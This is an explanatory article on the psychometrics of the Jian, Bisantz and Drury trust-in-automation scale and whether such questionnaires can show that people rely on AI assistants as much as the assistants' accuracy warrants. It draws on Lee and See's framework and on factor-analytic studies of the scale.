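# Can trust-in-automation questionnaires measure whether people rely on AI assistants as much as the assistants' accuracy warrants?

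## What has to match what: trust, reliance and the assistant's accuracy

Trust-in-automation questionnaires use rating questions to measure how much people trust a machine that does part of their work. Research in this field developed around autopilots, navigation systems and factory controllers. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to users of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, most often a 12-item one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury built for automated systems in the 1990s. They usually take their definition of trust from a review article by Lee and See (2004), *Trust in Automation*. The practical concern behind these measurements is reliance, meaning whether people act on the assistant's output when it is right and disregard it when it is wrong.

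Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, describe a postgraduate in biomedical AI at the University of Edinburgh, whom they call Ishaan. He trusted ChatGPT to check his grammar and to summarise. He had also begun to trust it to gather information, until he looked up the references it gave him and found that they did not exist. The survey sent to him and his fellow students included a rating of overall trust in ChatGPT, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). No number is obviously right for him, because he trusted it for some tasks and not for others.

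The 115 students who answered also rated their trust in ChatGPT for eleven separate tasks. Average trust was highest for summarising (3.05) and coding (3.01) and lowest for sourcing references (2.19). The overall trust rating averaged about 3.2, higher than any of the task ratings, but the endpoints of the scales had slightly different labels, so the gap may mean little. Overall trust had almost no correlation with trust for summarising (−0.04) or coding (0.09), the two things students used ChatGPT for most. Its strongest correlation, 0.31, was with trust for sourcing references, the task they trusted ChatGPT for least. Bouyzourn and Birch read this as a sign of automation bias, a readiness to believe a machine's confident output. It could also be that generally trusting students gave higher ratings where others had doubts. Either way, the overall rating is little help in judging whether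 a given student trusts ChatGPT for the right tasks.

### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in "a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter in study design. A participant who loses nothing by accepting a wrong answer is hardly vulnerable, so it is doubtful that their rating measures trust. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) make a similar point in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, based on research on trust between people, where cooperation without vulnerability does not require trust.

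By 2004, other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See separated these definitions using a framework from the social psychologists Fishbein and Ajzen, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. They classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In Ishaan's case, the belief would be that ChatGPT invents references. The attitude is his wariness about using it for them, and the intention might be to look up every reference before he cites it. The behaviour is whether he does so the night before a deadline.

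Trust "guides – but does not completely determine" reliance, as Lee and See put it, because something can go wrong at each step between them. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the machine and, above all, self-confidence affect whether people who trust a system intend to use it. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust in the system tended to choose manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended to choose the automatic controller. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they felt sure of themselves, than in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be mistaken. In another experiment, people preferred their own ability to that of an automatic system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Other obstacles, such as lack of time or a mistake in setting up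 the machine, can keep people from acting on their intention.

So people can rely on AI more than they trust it, or less. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, describes students who thought AI was worse than their human teachers but relied on it more because it was available. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports the opposite case. In that study, 20 computer science students gave five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts on the user's own computer. When the agent picked out the final version of an assignment for submission, students wanted to check its choice by hand because the consequences of a mistake would have been too serious, not because they doubted the answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) also cites experimental evidence that task complexity and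 uncertainty changed people's reliance on AI but not their trust in it.

Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) write in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that people often confuse appropriate trust with appropriate reliance because they do not clearly understand how the two terms are defined. They cite a 1994 conference paper by Bauhs and Cooke, which defined the calibration of trust as the relation between users' reliance and how dependably the system performed. The 1994 paper also found that information about the system helped users judge its performance but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) finds that researchers still measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the AI. If researchers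 use that count to measure both, they cannot tell when the two differ.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use a diagram to explain what it means for trust to match a machine's capability. The horizontal axis is the capability of the automation, the vertical axis is the person's trust, and the two are equal along a diagonal line. Calibration is the correspondence between trust and capability, so a well-calibrated person is on the line. A person above the line overtrusts the machine, and a person below it trusts the machine less than its capability warrants.

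In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley had named the corresponding failures of behaviour misuse, which is overreliance on automation, and disuse, which is the neglect or underuse of it. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours while its navigation system was malfunctioning, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. The diagram connects overtrust with misuse and too little trust with disuse, but these are only tendencies. A person may trust a system far too much and do no harm with it because they never have occasion to use it.

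Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor when a wide range of capability corresponds to only a narrow range of trust. Resolution is easy to confuse with calibration. To see the difference, suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time on summaries, 75% on tax questions and 50% on references, and two users rate their trust in it for each task from 0 to 100.

| | Summaries | Tax questions | References | Average |
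|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's accuracy | 95 | 75 | 50 | 73 |
| Ana's trust | 75 | 73 | 72 | 73 |
| Ben's trust | 65 | 45 | 20 | 43 |

Ben is badly calibrated because his trust is 30 points too low on every task, but his resolution is perfect because his trust falls by 45 points where accuracy falls by 45. Ana's trust changes by only 3 points over the same drop, leaving it 20 points too low for summaries and 22 points too high for references. Her average trust still matches the assistant's average accuracy exactly, so a researcher who asked only about her trust in "the system" would call her calibrated. Ben's ratings are arguably more useful for deciding which outputs to check, since they put the tasks in the right order with the right distances between them.

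Functional specificity is the degree to which people trust the separate functions of a machine differently instead of trusting the machine as a whole. Lee and See report that operators are capable of it. In process-control experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently. They also advise that specificity and resolution matter most where the automation's performance depends heavily on context, as it seems to for a general-purpose AI assistant. Unlike a pump controller, which has one task, an assistant is used for many tasks through the same interface. A questionnaire with only a question about the whole system cannot detect functional specificity, even if respondents trust some functions much more than others. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much empirical work measures trust with one global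 self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability.

Separate ratings for each task solve only part of this problem, because trust can vary between tasks for reasons other than accuracy. In the OpenClaw study, Pochampally and colleagues recorded average trust of 3.95 out of 5 when the agent recommended an internship and 3.10 when it wrote and sent an email to a professor. They attribute the drop mainly to the fact that the email went to another person and could not be unsent, but say their design cannot isolate the cause. (Students also rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks, at 3.70.) *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) likewise describes interviewees who needed more trust before acting when the stakes were higher. Such caution is sensible, but a score that falls when the stakes rise does not show that the person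 has noticed a change in accuracy, so a difference in trust between tasks is not enough to establish resolution.

Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time, including changes that come with a new situation. Lee and See describe trust as having inertia. A fault's effect on trust is largest at first and then fades roughly exponentially, with a time constant that expresses how quickly the person adjusts. A time-series model of this kind accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance. But people need evidence to adjust their trust, and they mostly get it by using the machine and seeing the results, which users of an AI assistant may never see. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants who got no feedback still followed a consistently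 wrong assistant 48% of the time, against 38% for a consistently right one.

The diagram's diagonal assumes that trust and capability are measured in the same unit, which is a problem for questionnaires. Ana and Ben stated their trust in points out of 100, but a mean of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 does not correspond to any percentage of correct answers, and Lee and See's account does not provide a conversion. Such a score can show whether trust rises and falls with accuracy, a property called resolution, but it cannot place a person above or below the diagonal, so it cannot establish overtrust on its own.

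Researchers also disagree about how finely reliance should match accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, adopts a strict standard, under which people rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that standard, someone who accepts every summary from the assistant in the table overrelies five times in a hundred. Lee and See are more lenient. They allow that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong, because monitoring also takes time and effort. Both positions seem defensible, and the choice probably depends on how much harm an error would do. A questionnaire that users fill in once per task can only be used with the lenient standard, because it might show that a person expects few errors in summaries but not whether they would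 spot one.

### What trust rests on

People can base trust on three kinds of information about a machine. Lee and See call them performance (what it does, and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They correspond roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in one another. For example, a user might trust an assistant because its last twenty answers were right, which is performance, or because its maker seems to mean well, which is purpose.

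Of the three bases of trust, only performance is directly connected with accuracy. When participants rated a pasteurisation system on all three, changes in how well the system performed explained more of the variance in the performance ratings than in the other two. A questionnaire that mixes items on all three should therefore follow accuracy less closely than one about performance alone, even if every respondent answers sensibly. People can also trust a system before they have seen it perform. In one experiment, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with high trust based on that purpose. New users of a famous assistant are presumably in a similar position.

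Lee and See expected people to trust automation more if they could understand its algorithms and the algorithms seemed capable of the task. Among the Edinburgh students, those who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT slightly less, giving it an average trust rating of 3.06, compared with 3.35 from the rest. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it fits Lee and See's advice that designers aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

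### Two words with two meanings

"Reliability" is the most confusing term, because engineers use it for how dependably a machine performs and psychologists use it for how consistently a questionnaire measures. Lee and See use it in both senses. They give a test-retest reliability of 0.56 for a questionnaire on trust between people, which respondents answered twice, seven months apart. They also report that trust drops steeply once the reliability of automation falls below some level, which different studies put at 90%, 70% or 60%. Because the two properties are unrelated, it is safer to call them AI accuracy, meaning how often the assistant is right on a given kind of task, and scale reliability, meaning how consistent the questionnaire's scores are.

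"Distrust" is harder because its two meanings look alike. Lee and See use it to mean trust that falls short of capability. On that definition, a person can trust an assistant a great deal and still "distrust" it, if the assistant is better than they think. A person with almost no trust in a useless assistant does not distrust it, because their trust matches its capability. Later authors mostly use the word to mean an attitude. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) distinguish two views of that attitude. On the older view, trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single dimension, so more of one is less of the other. On the two-dimensional view, they are separate attitudes, and a person can have much or little of each.

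Visser and colleagues explain the two-dimensional view using work by the organisational psychologist Lewicki and his co-authors. In this view, low trust is a lack of hope and confidence, while high distrust is wariness and suspicion. Someone with high trust and high distrust makes full use of an opportunity while watching for trouble. That sounds like a good way to treat an AI assistant, which may be part of the view's appeal, but the evidence for it is thin, and Visser and colleagues concede that few studies have tested it. The dispute matters in practice because the Jian scale contains both trust and distrust items, and researchers have to decide whether to combine them into one score. "Undertrust" is a clearer word than "distrust" for the mismatch Lee and See describe.

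### Four conditions for a questionnaire

A questionnaire scale is a set of questions or statements, called items, whose answers researchers combine into a score for something they cannot observe directly. Validating a scale means checking that the score is consistent and measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers can use a validated scale to learn about calibrated reliance on an AI assistant only if four conditions hold, and each condition needs its own evidence.

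1. The items measure something stable. If neither the assistant nor the person's experience of it has changed, the score should stay about the same, and the items should broadly agree with one another. Trust itself does move, so a score that drops after a run of errors is no fault in the scale.
2. Scores are comparable across tasks. A 5 for summaries has to stand for as much trust as a 5 for references. This could fail if, say, users take "dependable" to mean "leaves nothing out" when they think of summaries and "makes nothing up" when they think of references.
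3. Scores follow AI accuracy. They should be higher for the tasks on which the assistant is right more often, and by more than Ana's 3 points.
4. Scores follow reliance. Where people report more trust, they should also adopt more of the assistant's answers or leave more of them unchecked. The student at 2 AM is a counterexample.

Even meeting all four conditions does not guarantee that people rely on the assistant where it is accurate. Suppose that, across a set of tasks, trust scores have a correlation of *a* = 0.5 with accuracy and *b* = 0.5 with reliance, which would satisfy the third and fourth conditions reasonably well. The correlation between accuracy and reliance can then lie anywhere in the range *ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)), which here is −0.5 to 1. People might therefore follow the assistant more on tasks where it is wrong more often. If *a* and *b* are equal, both must exceed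 about 0.71 to guarantee a positive correlation between accuracy and reliance. A study of calibrated reliance therefore has to compare reliance with accuracy directly, however good its questionnaire.

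## How the Jian, Bisantz and Drury scale was built

By the mid-1990s, researchers had written several questionnaires on trust in machines, basing the items on their own theories of trust, some of which came from studies of romantic couples. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, tried to find the items empirically, by asking people which words they connect with trust. They also wanted to check the common assumptions that distrust is the opposite of trust and that people mean the same thing by trusting a machine as by trusting a person. They did the work at the State University of New York at Buffalo under a US Air Force contract, and Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a journal version in 2000.

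### From 138 words to 30

In the first study, seven graduate students of linguistics or English wrote down what they understood by trust and distrust between people, in automation and in general. They then judged 138 words that Jian and colleagues had collected from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. For each word, they chose between "positively related to trust", "negatively related to trust", "not related to trust" and "don't know".

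Jian and colleagues dropped a word if at least four of the seven students called it unrelated in all three contexts. They also dropped words that some students judged positive and others negative, such as "assertion". But they kept words from earlier trust questionnaires even if the students saw no relation to trust. "Familiarity" survived on this exception, and it later became item 12 of the scale. The students' written descriptions supplied 38 new words, and 96 words went forward to the second study. (The printed counts do not add up, since 138 minus 60 dropped words plus 38 new ones is 116, and the degrees of freedom in a later test would fit 112.)

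The second study had 120 participants from the university, all native English speakers, in six groups. Each group rated how the 96 words related to either trust or distrust, while thinking of people, automated systems or nothing in particular. They used a seven-point scale from "negatively related" to "positively related". For automated systems, the five words most related to trust were trustworthy, loyalty, reliability, honor and familiarity. People don't usually expect loyalty from a machine, so participants may have been thinking more about the word "trust" than about automated systems.

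Jian and colleagues needed a shorter list for the third study because participants had to compare every word with every other. For each of the three contexts, they took the ten words most positively related to trust and the ten most negatively related. The contexts shared so many words that this produced 15 positive and 15 negative words, rather than the 30 of each it would have produced with no overlap. Jian and colleagues took this overlap as evidence that people understand trust similarly in all three contexts. Pooling the lists meant that a word could reach the automation group because it ranked high for trust between people, which is probably why "love" was included.

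Thirty new participants, ten for each context, then rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs of the 30 words, from 1 ("Totally different") to 7 ("Almost the same"). One example screen shows the pair "Love" and "Sneaky", to be rated for similarity in relation to trust between people and automated systems. The task took one to two hours.

To check that ten people per group were enough, Jian and colleagues calculated how much the average ratings changed with each added participant. In the automation group, the sum of squared changes fell from 450 at the second participant to 3.2 at the tenth. The sum would have shrunk anyway, because a tenth person moves the average by only a tenth of their difference from the average of the other nine. With that effect removed, the tenth participant typically differed from the others' average by about 0.9 points per word pair, which is fairly good agreement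 on a seven-point scale. The averages do not look like noise, although ten people is still a small basis for a questionnaire.

### From words to statements

Jian and colleagues first tried factor analysis, which groups answers that vary together and attributes each group to an unobserved quantity, or factor. They applied it to the ratings from the second study and kept enough factors to explain at least 75% of the variance, which gave eight factors for automation. The results were hard to interpret. In the analysis of general trust, for instance, "cruel" and "reliability" formed a factor of their own. Jian and colleagues pointed out that two words can be equally related to trust without being related to each other. They therefore applied cluster analysis to the similarity ratings instead.

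Their version of cluster analysis starts with each word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. The similarity of two clusters is the average similarity of all word pairs with one word from each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "lie" and "deception" have a similarity of 6.5, "cruel" and "harm" have 5.5, and every other pair has 3. The first merger joins "lie" with "deception", the second joins "cruel" with "harm", and the third joins those two clusters at a similarity of 3. The mergers form a tree, and the researcher chooses the similarity level at which to cut it. Here, a cut at 5 leaves two clusters and a cut at 6 leaves three.

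Jian and colleagues had to choose where to cut the automation tree, because the similarity ratings do not determine this. Their factor analysis had produced 11 to 13 groups of words for each type of trust, so they cut the tree to get a similar number. This gave 12 clusters, and they wrote one statement for each.

| Item | Words in the cluster | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Betray, cheat, deception, falsity, lie, misleading, phony | The system is deceptive |
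| 2 | Sneaky, steal | The system behaves in an underhanded manner |
| 3 | Distrust, mistrust, suspicion | I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs |
| 4 | Beware | I am wary of the system |
| 5 | Cruel, harm | The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome |
| 6 | Assurance, confidence | I am confident in the system |
| 7 | Security | The system provides security |
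| 8 | Honor, integrity | The system has integrity |
| 9 | Fidelity, loyalty | The system is dependable |
| 10 | Friendship, honesty, love, promise, reliability, trustworthy | The system is reliable |
| 11 | Entrust | I can trust the system |
| 12 | Familiarity | I am familiar with the system |

Respondents rate each statement by marking a point on a line from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). According to the instructions, the mark should describe their feeling of trust, or their impression of the system, "while operating a machine". The 1998 report has no scoring rule. Researchers who score trust and distrust separately average items 6 to 12 for trust and items 1 to 5 for distrust.

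It also does not explain how the words became statements. Some steps are easy to follow, such as the one from "beware" to "I am wary of the system", but others change the meaning. A person can feel secure with a system that does not "provide security", and someone who calls a machine reliable is unlikely to be reporting friendship or love. Each cluster became one item regardless of its size, so the single word "beware" counts as much as the seven words behind "The system is deceptive".

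Jian and colleagues write that they used the clusters from the tree for trust in automation, but these clusters follow the order of the words in the tree captioned as trust between people. The most likely explanation is that the two captions were swapped. Jian and colleagues write in the text that "suspicion" is grouped with both "distrust" and "mistrust" for automation, and that "fidelity" stands alone for trust between people. Both descriptions fit the trees only if the captions are switched.

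The mixture of items affects how closely scores follow an AI's accuracy. In Lee and See's terms, "dependable" and "reliable" are about performance, while deception, underhandedness and integrity relate more to a system's purpose or the way it works. Familiarity can grow with use even if the system is often wrong. Suppose a student discovers that an assistant invents references, so he lowers his answers to items 9 and 10 by three points each and changes no others. His trust score falls by only about 0.86 points, even though he has completely changed his mind about whether the assistant is dependable.

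### Are trust and distrust opposites?

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension, and that researchers do not need separate questionnaires for them. They drew the same conclusion in a conference paper, *Towards an empirically determined scale of trust in computerized systems* (1998), which covers only the first two studies. They based it on the second study, in which they correlated the words' average relation to trust with their average relation to distrust. The correlation was −0.96 for trust in general and −0.95 both for trust in people and for trust in automated systems. Squaring 0.95 gives about 0.90, so they reasoned that any other factor could explain at most 10% of the variance.

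That is 10% of the variance between words. The correlation shows that English speakers who connect "honesty" with trust and "lie" with distrust also think that "honesty" is far from distrust and "lie" far from trust. Whether a person who trusts a particular system more also distrusts it less is a separate matter, and a correlation across words cannot answer it. An invented example makes the difference visible. Here are four words with their average ratings:

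| Word | Relation to trust | Relation to distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 7 | 1 |
| Reliability | 6 | 2 |
| Suspicion | 2 | 6 |
| Lie | 1 | 7 |

The correlation across these words is exactly −1. Now suppose that four people who all agree with those ratings use the same AI assistant and fill in the Jian scale:

| User | Trust score | Distrust score |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | 6 | 5 |
| Dev | 6 | 2 |
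| Ella | 3 | 5 |
| Finn | 3 | 2 |

The correlation across the users is 0. Carla and Finn both understand the words. Carla finds the assistant dependable but is still wary of it, perhaps because it is usually right and once misled her badly. Finn has little confidence in it but isn't suspicious of it either, as someone who had barely tried it might feel.

The 1998 data could not have revealed anyone like Carla or Finn, because different people rated the words for trust and for distrust. Averaging over each group also removed the disagreements between individuals, which tends to push a negative correlation closer to −1. In the similarity ratings, the words formed two large clusters, one for trust and one for distrust, but this would happen whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes or opposite ends of a single dimension.

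Jian and colleagues had a precedent for doubting that opposite words imply a single dimension. They modelled their studies on Drury's earlier work with Zhang and Helander, *Identifying factors of comfort and discomfort in sitting* (1996). In that study, 42 participants rated the similarity of every pair of 43 descriptors of how sitting feels, 903 pairs in all. Two main factors emerged, and the researchers concluded that comfort and discomfort are "different and complementary entities"; a chair can, for example, be soft and still hurt one's back.

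People's trust and distrust scores could still be strongly negatively correlated. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* reports a correlation of −0.79 across respondents between the trust and distrust items of a newer questionnaire. That leaves 38% of the variance unshared, compared with 10% for the correlation across words, though measurement error probably accounts for some of the difference. Later factor analyses of the Jian scale itself have mostly found two factors, according to *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* and *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*.

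### The test that Jian and colleagues asked for

None of the 157 participants in the three studies used an automated system as part of the research or answered the finished 12-item questionnaire. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and wrote that it might help predict the joint performance of people and systems "once validated".

Jian, Bisantz and Drury proposed validating the scale by recording how participants use an automated control system or a source of information as its quality changes. The scale would be validated if participants relied on the system less and rated it lower on at least some of the items as it got worse. To test the scale's reliability, they suggested checking whether changes in quality affect ratings consistently across participants, or in the same participants over time.

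This is a sensible test, and it covers two of the four conditions for a questionnaire, because scores have to follow both the system's accuracy and people's reliance on it. But a weak form of the test is easy to pass. If accuracy dropped from 95% to 50%, a small but consistent fall in ratings would count as a success, even though someone whose trust changes so little has poor resolution. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because reliance can differ from trust for reasons unrelated to the questionnaire, such as a lack of time. The test also concerns one system that changes over time, whereas an AI assistant's accuracy differs between tasks on the same afternoon.

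What participants judged also differs from what the items describe. Jian and colleagues wrote that they had designed the scale around a "non-directed" feeling about automated systems in general, not around a particular system participants had used. They thought this general tendency could serve as a baseline for later predicting trust in a particular system. But the items all refer to "the system", and researchers who give them to ChatGPT users want to measure trust in ChatGPT.

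*Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000) describes an early experiment with the scale on how the cause of a failure affects trust and use. According to the abstract, the experiment "demonstrated the use" of the scale, a weaker result than the validation Jian and colleagues had described.

### A modern rating of the 1990s work

*The human-robot interaction scale database* (Saad, Roesler and colleagues, 2026) describes a public George Mason University website that rates 53 questionnaires used in research on people and robots. At least two trained raters check the paper behind each questionnaire against 13 yes-or-no questions and settle disagreements by discussion. The entry for the Jian scale cites the 2000 journal version and gives it 6 out of 13 points (46%). The last column below adds what the 1998 report contains on each point.

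| Question | Met? | In the 1998 report |
|---|---|---|
| Is the construct (the attitude to be measured) defined? | No | No definition of trust adopted |
| Do the final items capture it as defined? | No | No definition to compare them with |
| Is the source of the items discussed? | Yes | Earlier questionnaires, dictionaries, thesauri, students' descriptions |
| Is the full initial set of items reported? | Yes | A printed word list |
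| Were there ten participants per initial item? | No | 120 participants for 96 words |
| Was there a factor analysis or similar? | Yes | On ratings of words |
| Is the number of factors explained? | Yes | Enough to explain 75% of the variance |
| Are loadings (each item's link to its factor) given for all items? | No | Only lists of words for each factor |
| Is the removal of items described? | Yes | Rules for dropping words |
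| Are the final items listed? | Yes | All 12 |
| Was the factor structure tested again? | No | No data on the 12 items |
| Is scale reliability reported? | No | Only the stability of similarity ratings |
| Is a test of validity reported? | No | Left to future work |

The 46% score is, if anything, too high, because the scale earned several of its points for work on single words. The reviewers note that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements during development, and they call the factor analysis and its interpretation "non-standard". Citing only the original paper does not support the claim that the Jian scale is "validated", because that paper reports no validation.

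The rating is less useful for choosing between questionnaires. In the HRI Scale Database, trust scales are rated from 23% to 85%, and a later trust-in-automation questionnaire by Körber is rated 62%. Each of the 13 rating questions counts for almost 8 percentage points. In a sample of the scales, two raters gave the same answer about 85% of the time, so they would typically differ on two questions before discussion. The top-rated trust scale concerns industrial robots and includes the item "I knew the gripper would not drop the components", which does not apply to a chatbot.

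The Jian scale is also at a disadvantage because of its age. Saad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between a questionnaire's year of publication and its rating, and suggest that older questionnaires score lower partly because their developers did not have today's methods. They advise against discarding a questionnaire just because its rating is imperfect. The database also rates each paper separately, so evidence other researchers have gathered on the 12 items since 2000 does not raise the original paper's 46% rating.

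## Testing the scale's structure and consistency

To interpret a score on the Jian scale, researchers need to know whether its 12 statements measure one attitude or several, and how consistently. They work this out from the correlations between the ratings people give to all 12 statements when assessing a system. If two statements measure the same attitude, people who hold it strongly should give both high ratings.

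In an invented example, a large group of people rate an assistant, and the researcher reverses the five distrust items by subtracting each answer from 8, so that a higher number always means more trust. Any two distrust items then correlate at 0.7, as do any two trust items, but a distrust item and a trust item correlate at only 0.4.

### From correlations to factors

Researchers often begin with exploratory factor analysis, in which they do not specify in advance which items belong together. They first calculate eigenvalues to decide how many factors to keep. Each eigenvalue is the variance that one more factor would account for, in units of one item's variance. In the invented data, the first two eigenvalues are 6.97 and 2.03, and the other ten are 0.30 each. Two factors therefore account for as much variance as nine of the 12 items, and any further factor would account for less than one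 item. Researchers keep the factors that come before the eigenvalues level off, or those whose eigenvalues are larger than the corresponding ones from random data (parallel analysis). Either method gives two factors here.

Researchers next estimate the loadings, which express how strongly each item is linked to each factor. They then "rotate" the solution, re-expressing it so that each item loads mainly on one factor. An oblique rotation allows the factors to correlate, which makes sense for trust and distrust. One common rule is that an item should load at least 0.40 on its main factor and no more than 0.30 on any other, with a gap of at least 0.20 between its main loading and the next highest.

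In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify the structure first and then check how well it reproduces the correlations, ideally with new respondents. The predicted correlation between two items on the same factor is the product of their loadings. For items on different factors, it is that product multiplied by the correlation between the factors. In the invented data, loadings of 0.84 and a factor correlation of 0.57 reproduce the correlations both within each group of items (0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7) and between the groups (0.7 × 0.57 is about 0.4). A single factor would predict too little correlation within the groups, too much between them, or both.

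Real correlations never match the model's predictions exactly. The basic measure of misfit is χ² (chi-squared), but in large samples a χ² test rejects almost any model, however small its errors. Researchers therefore rely on three fit indices, usually with cutoffs from a 1999 article by Hu and Bentler.

| Fit index | What it measures | Usual cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) | Misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size | Below 0.06 |
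| SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) | Typical gap between observed and predicted correlations | 0.08 or less |
| CFI (comparative fit index) | Share of misfit removed, compared with a model in which no items correlate | 0.95 or more |

The RMSEA is √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))), where N is the number of respondents and df is the degrees of freedom, the number of variances and covariances among the items minus the number of values estimated in the model. Twelve items have 78 variances and covariances. A one-factor model has 12 loadings and 12 error variances to estimate, which leaves 54 degrees of freedom. A two-factor model also includes the correlation between the factors, which leaves 53.

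### What alpha and omega can show

The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, it depends only on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r̄*:

α = *k r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*)

Researchers commonly call an alpha above 0.80 good. A high alpha doesn't show that all the items measure the same thing, though researchers often read it that way. In the invented data, 31 pairs of items (10 pairs of distrust items and 21 pairs of trust items) have a correlation of 0.7, and 35 mixed pairs have a correlation of 0.4. The average is 0.54, so alpha is 12 × 0.54 / (1 + 11 × 0.54), or about 0.93. Alpha would be just as high if all 66 pairs had a correlation of 0.54, in which case a single factor would fit perfectly. Even if the trust items were uncorrelated with the distrust items, alpha would be 0.85.

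*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* reports an alpha of 0.95 for the whole questionnaire, 0.94 for its trust items and 0.93 for its distrust items. Readers can't tell from these figures whether the questionnaire measures one attitude or two.

Omega is a newer alternative that researchers calculate from the loadings. For items on a single factor, with standardised loadings λ, it is

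ω = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²))

Omega is a better choice than alpha for the Jian scale because it doesn't require every item to be equally closely tied to trust. On this scale, "I am familiar with the system" has a much weaker link to trust than "The system is reliable". In practice, alpha and omega often differ by only 0.01. Researchers should calculate whichever one they use after the factor analysis, separately for each factor.

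Neither alpha nor omega measures whether scores are stable over time. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the same people about an unchanged system twice.

### Two factors fit better than one

In *Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust*, Spain, Bustamente and Bliss (2008) made a first attempt to validate the finished scale, using automation rather than AI. They found one factor for trust and one for distrust. Some later researchers describe these two factors as independent, while others describe them as correlated.

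Cai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version*, translated the scale and gave it to two samples of Chinese adults. An exploratory factor analysis of the first sample (310 people) produced two factors, with eigenvalues of 5.67 and 2.27, and every item loaded on the expected factor. A two-factor model fitted the second sample's answers well (508 people), with an RMSEA of 0.05, an SRMR of 0.05 and a CFI of 0.97. The χ² of 122.97, with 53 degrees of freedom, gives the same RMSEA (√(69.97 / (53 × 507)), or about 0.05). Cronbach's alpha for the scale was 0.89 in the first sample and 0.85 in the second.

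Cai and colleagues wrote that they had replicated the original scale's structure, although Jian and colleagues had concluded that trust and distrust form a single dimension. They report fit indices only for the two-factor model, so readers can't tell how much worse a one-factor model would have fit. They also don't describe a particular system that participants were asked to rate, so the good fit may apply only to people's general attitude to automation, not to their trust in a particular assistant.

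The first results for AI came from a 2023 study by Perrig, Scharowski and Brühlmann, in which the AI estimated property prices. The study, which Scharowski and colleagues describe as preliminary, supported a two-factor structure, but the AI always performed well and the stakes were low. The larger study that followed addressed both limitations.

In that study, 1,485 people in the United States each watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI behaved well in one video and badly in the other. The good chatbot correctly answered simple questions, such as whether a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. After each video, participants filled in the Jian scale with "the AI" in place of "the system",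 which produced 2,970 responses.

A one-factor model missed all three cutoffs, with an RMSEA of 0.157, an SRMR of 0.085 and a CFI of 0.887. The loadings suggest that the single factor mainly reflects the seven trust items and leaves much of what the distrust items have in common unexplained. For example, the distrust items "deceptive" and "underhanded" load 0.59 and 0.48 in the one-factor model, which implies a correlation of 0.28 between them. In the two-factor model they load 0.74 and 0.68, which implies a correlation of 0.50.

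The two-factor model had an SRMR of 0.051 and a CFI of 0.952, both within the cutoffs. But its RMSEA was 0.103, well above the researchers' own cutoff of 0.06. They recommended using the scale with two factors. Their data support the claim that two factors describe the answers better than one does, but not that two factors describe them well.

Removing weak items did not solve the problem. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, reported an exploratory analysis in which item 4, "I am wary of the AI", loaded 0.46 on the trust factor and 0.42 on the distrust factor. Item 12, on familiarity, shared only about a quarter of its variance with the factors. The researchers advised dropping both items. Without them, the CFI rose slightly to 0.961, but the RMSEA was 0.110, no better than with all 12 items. The published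 version of the paper keeps every item.

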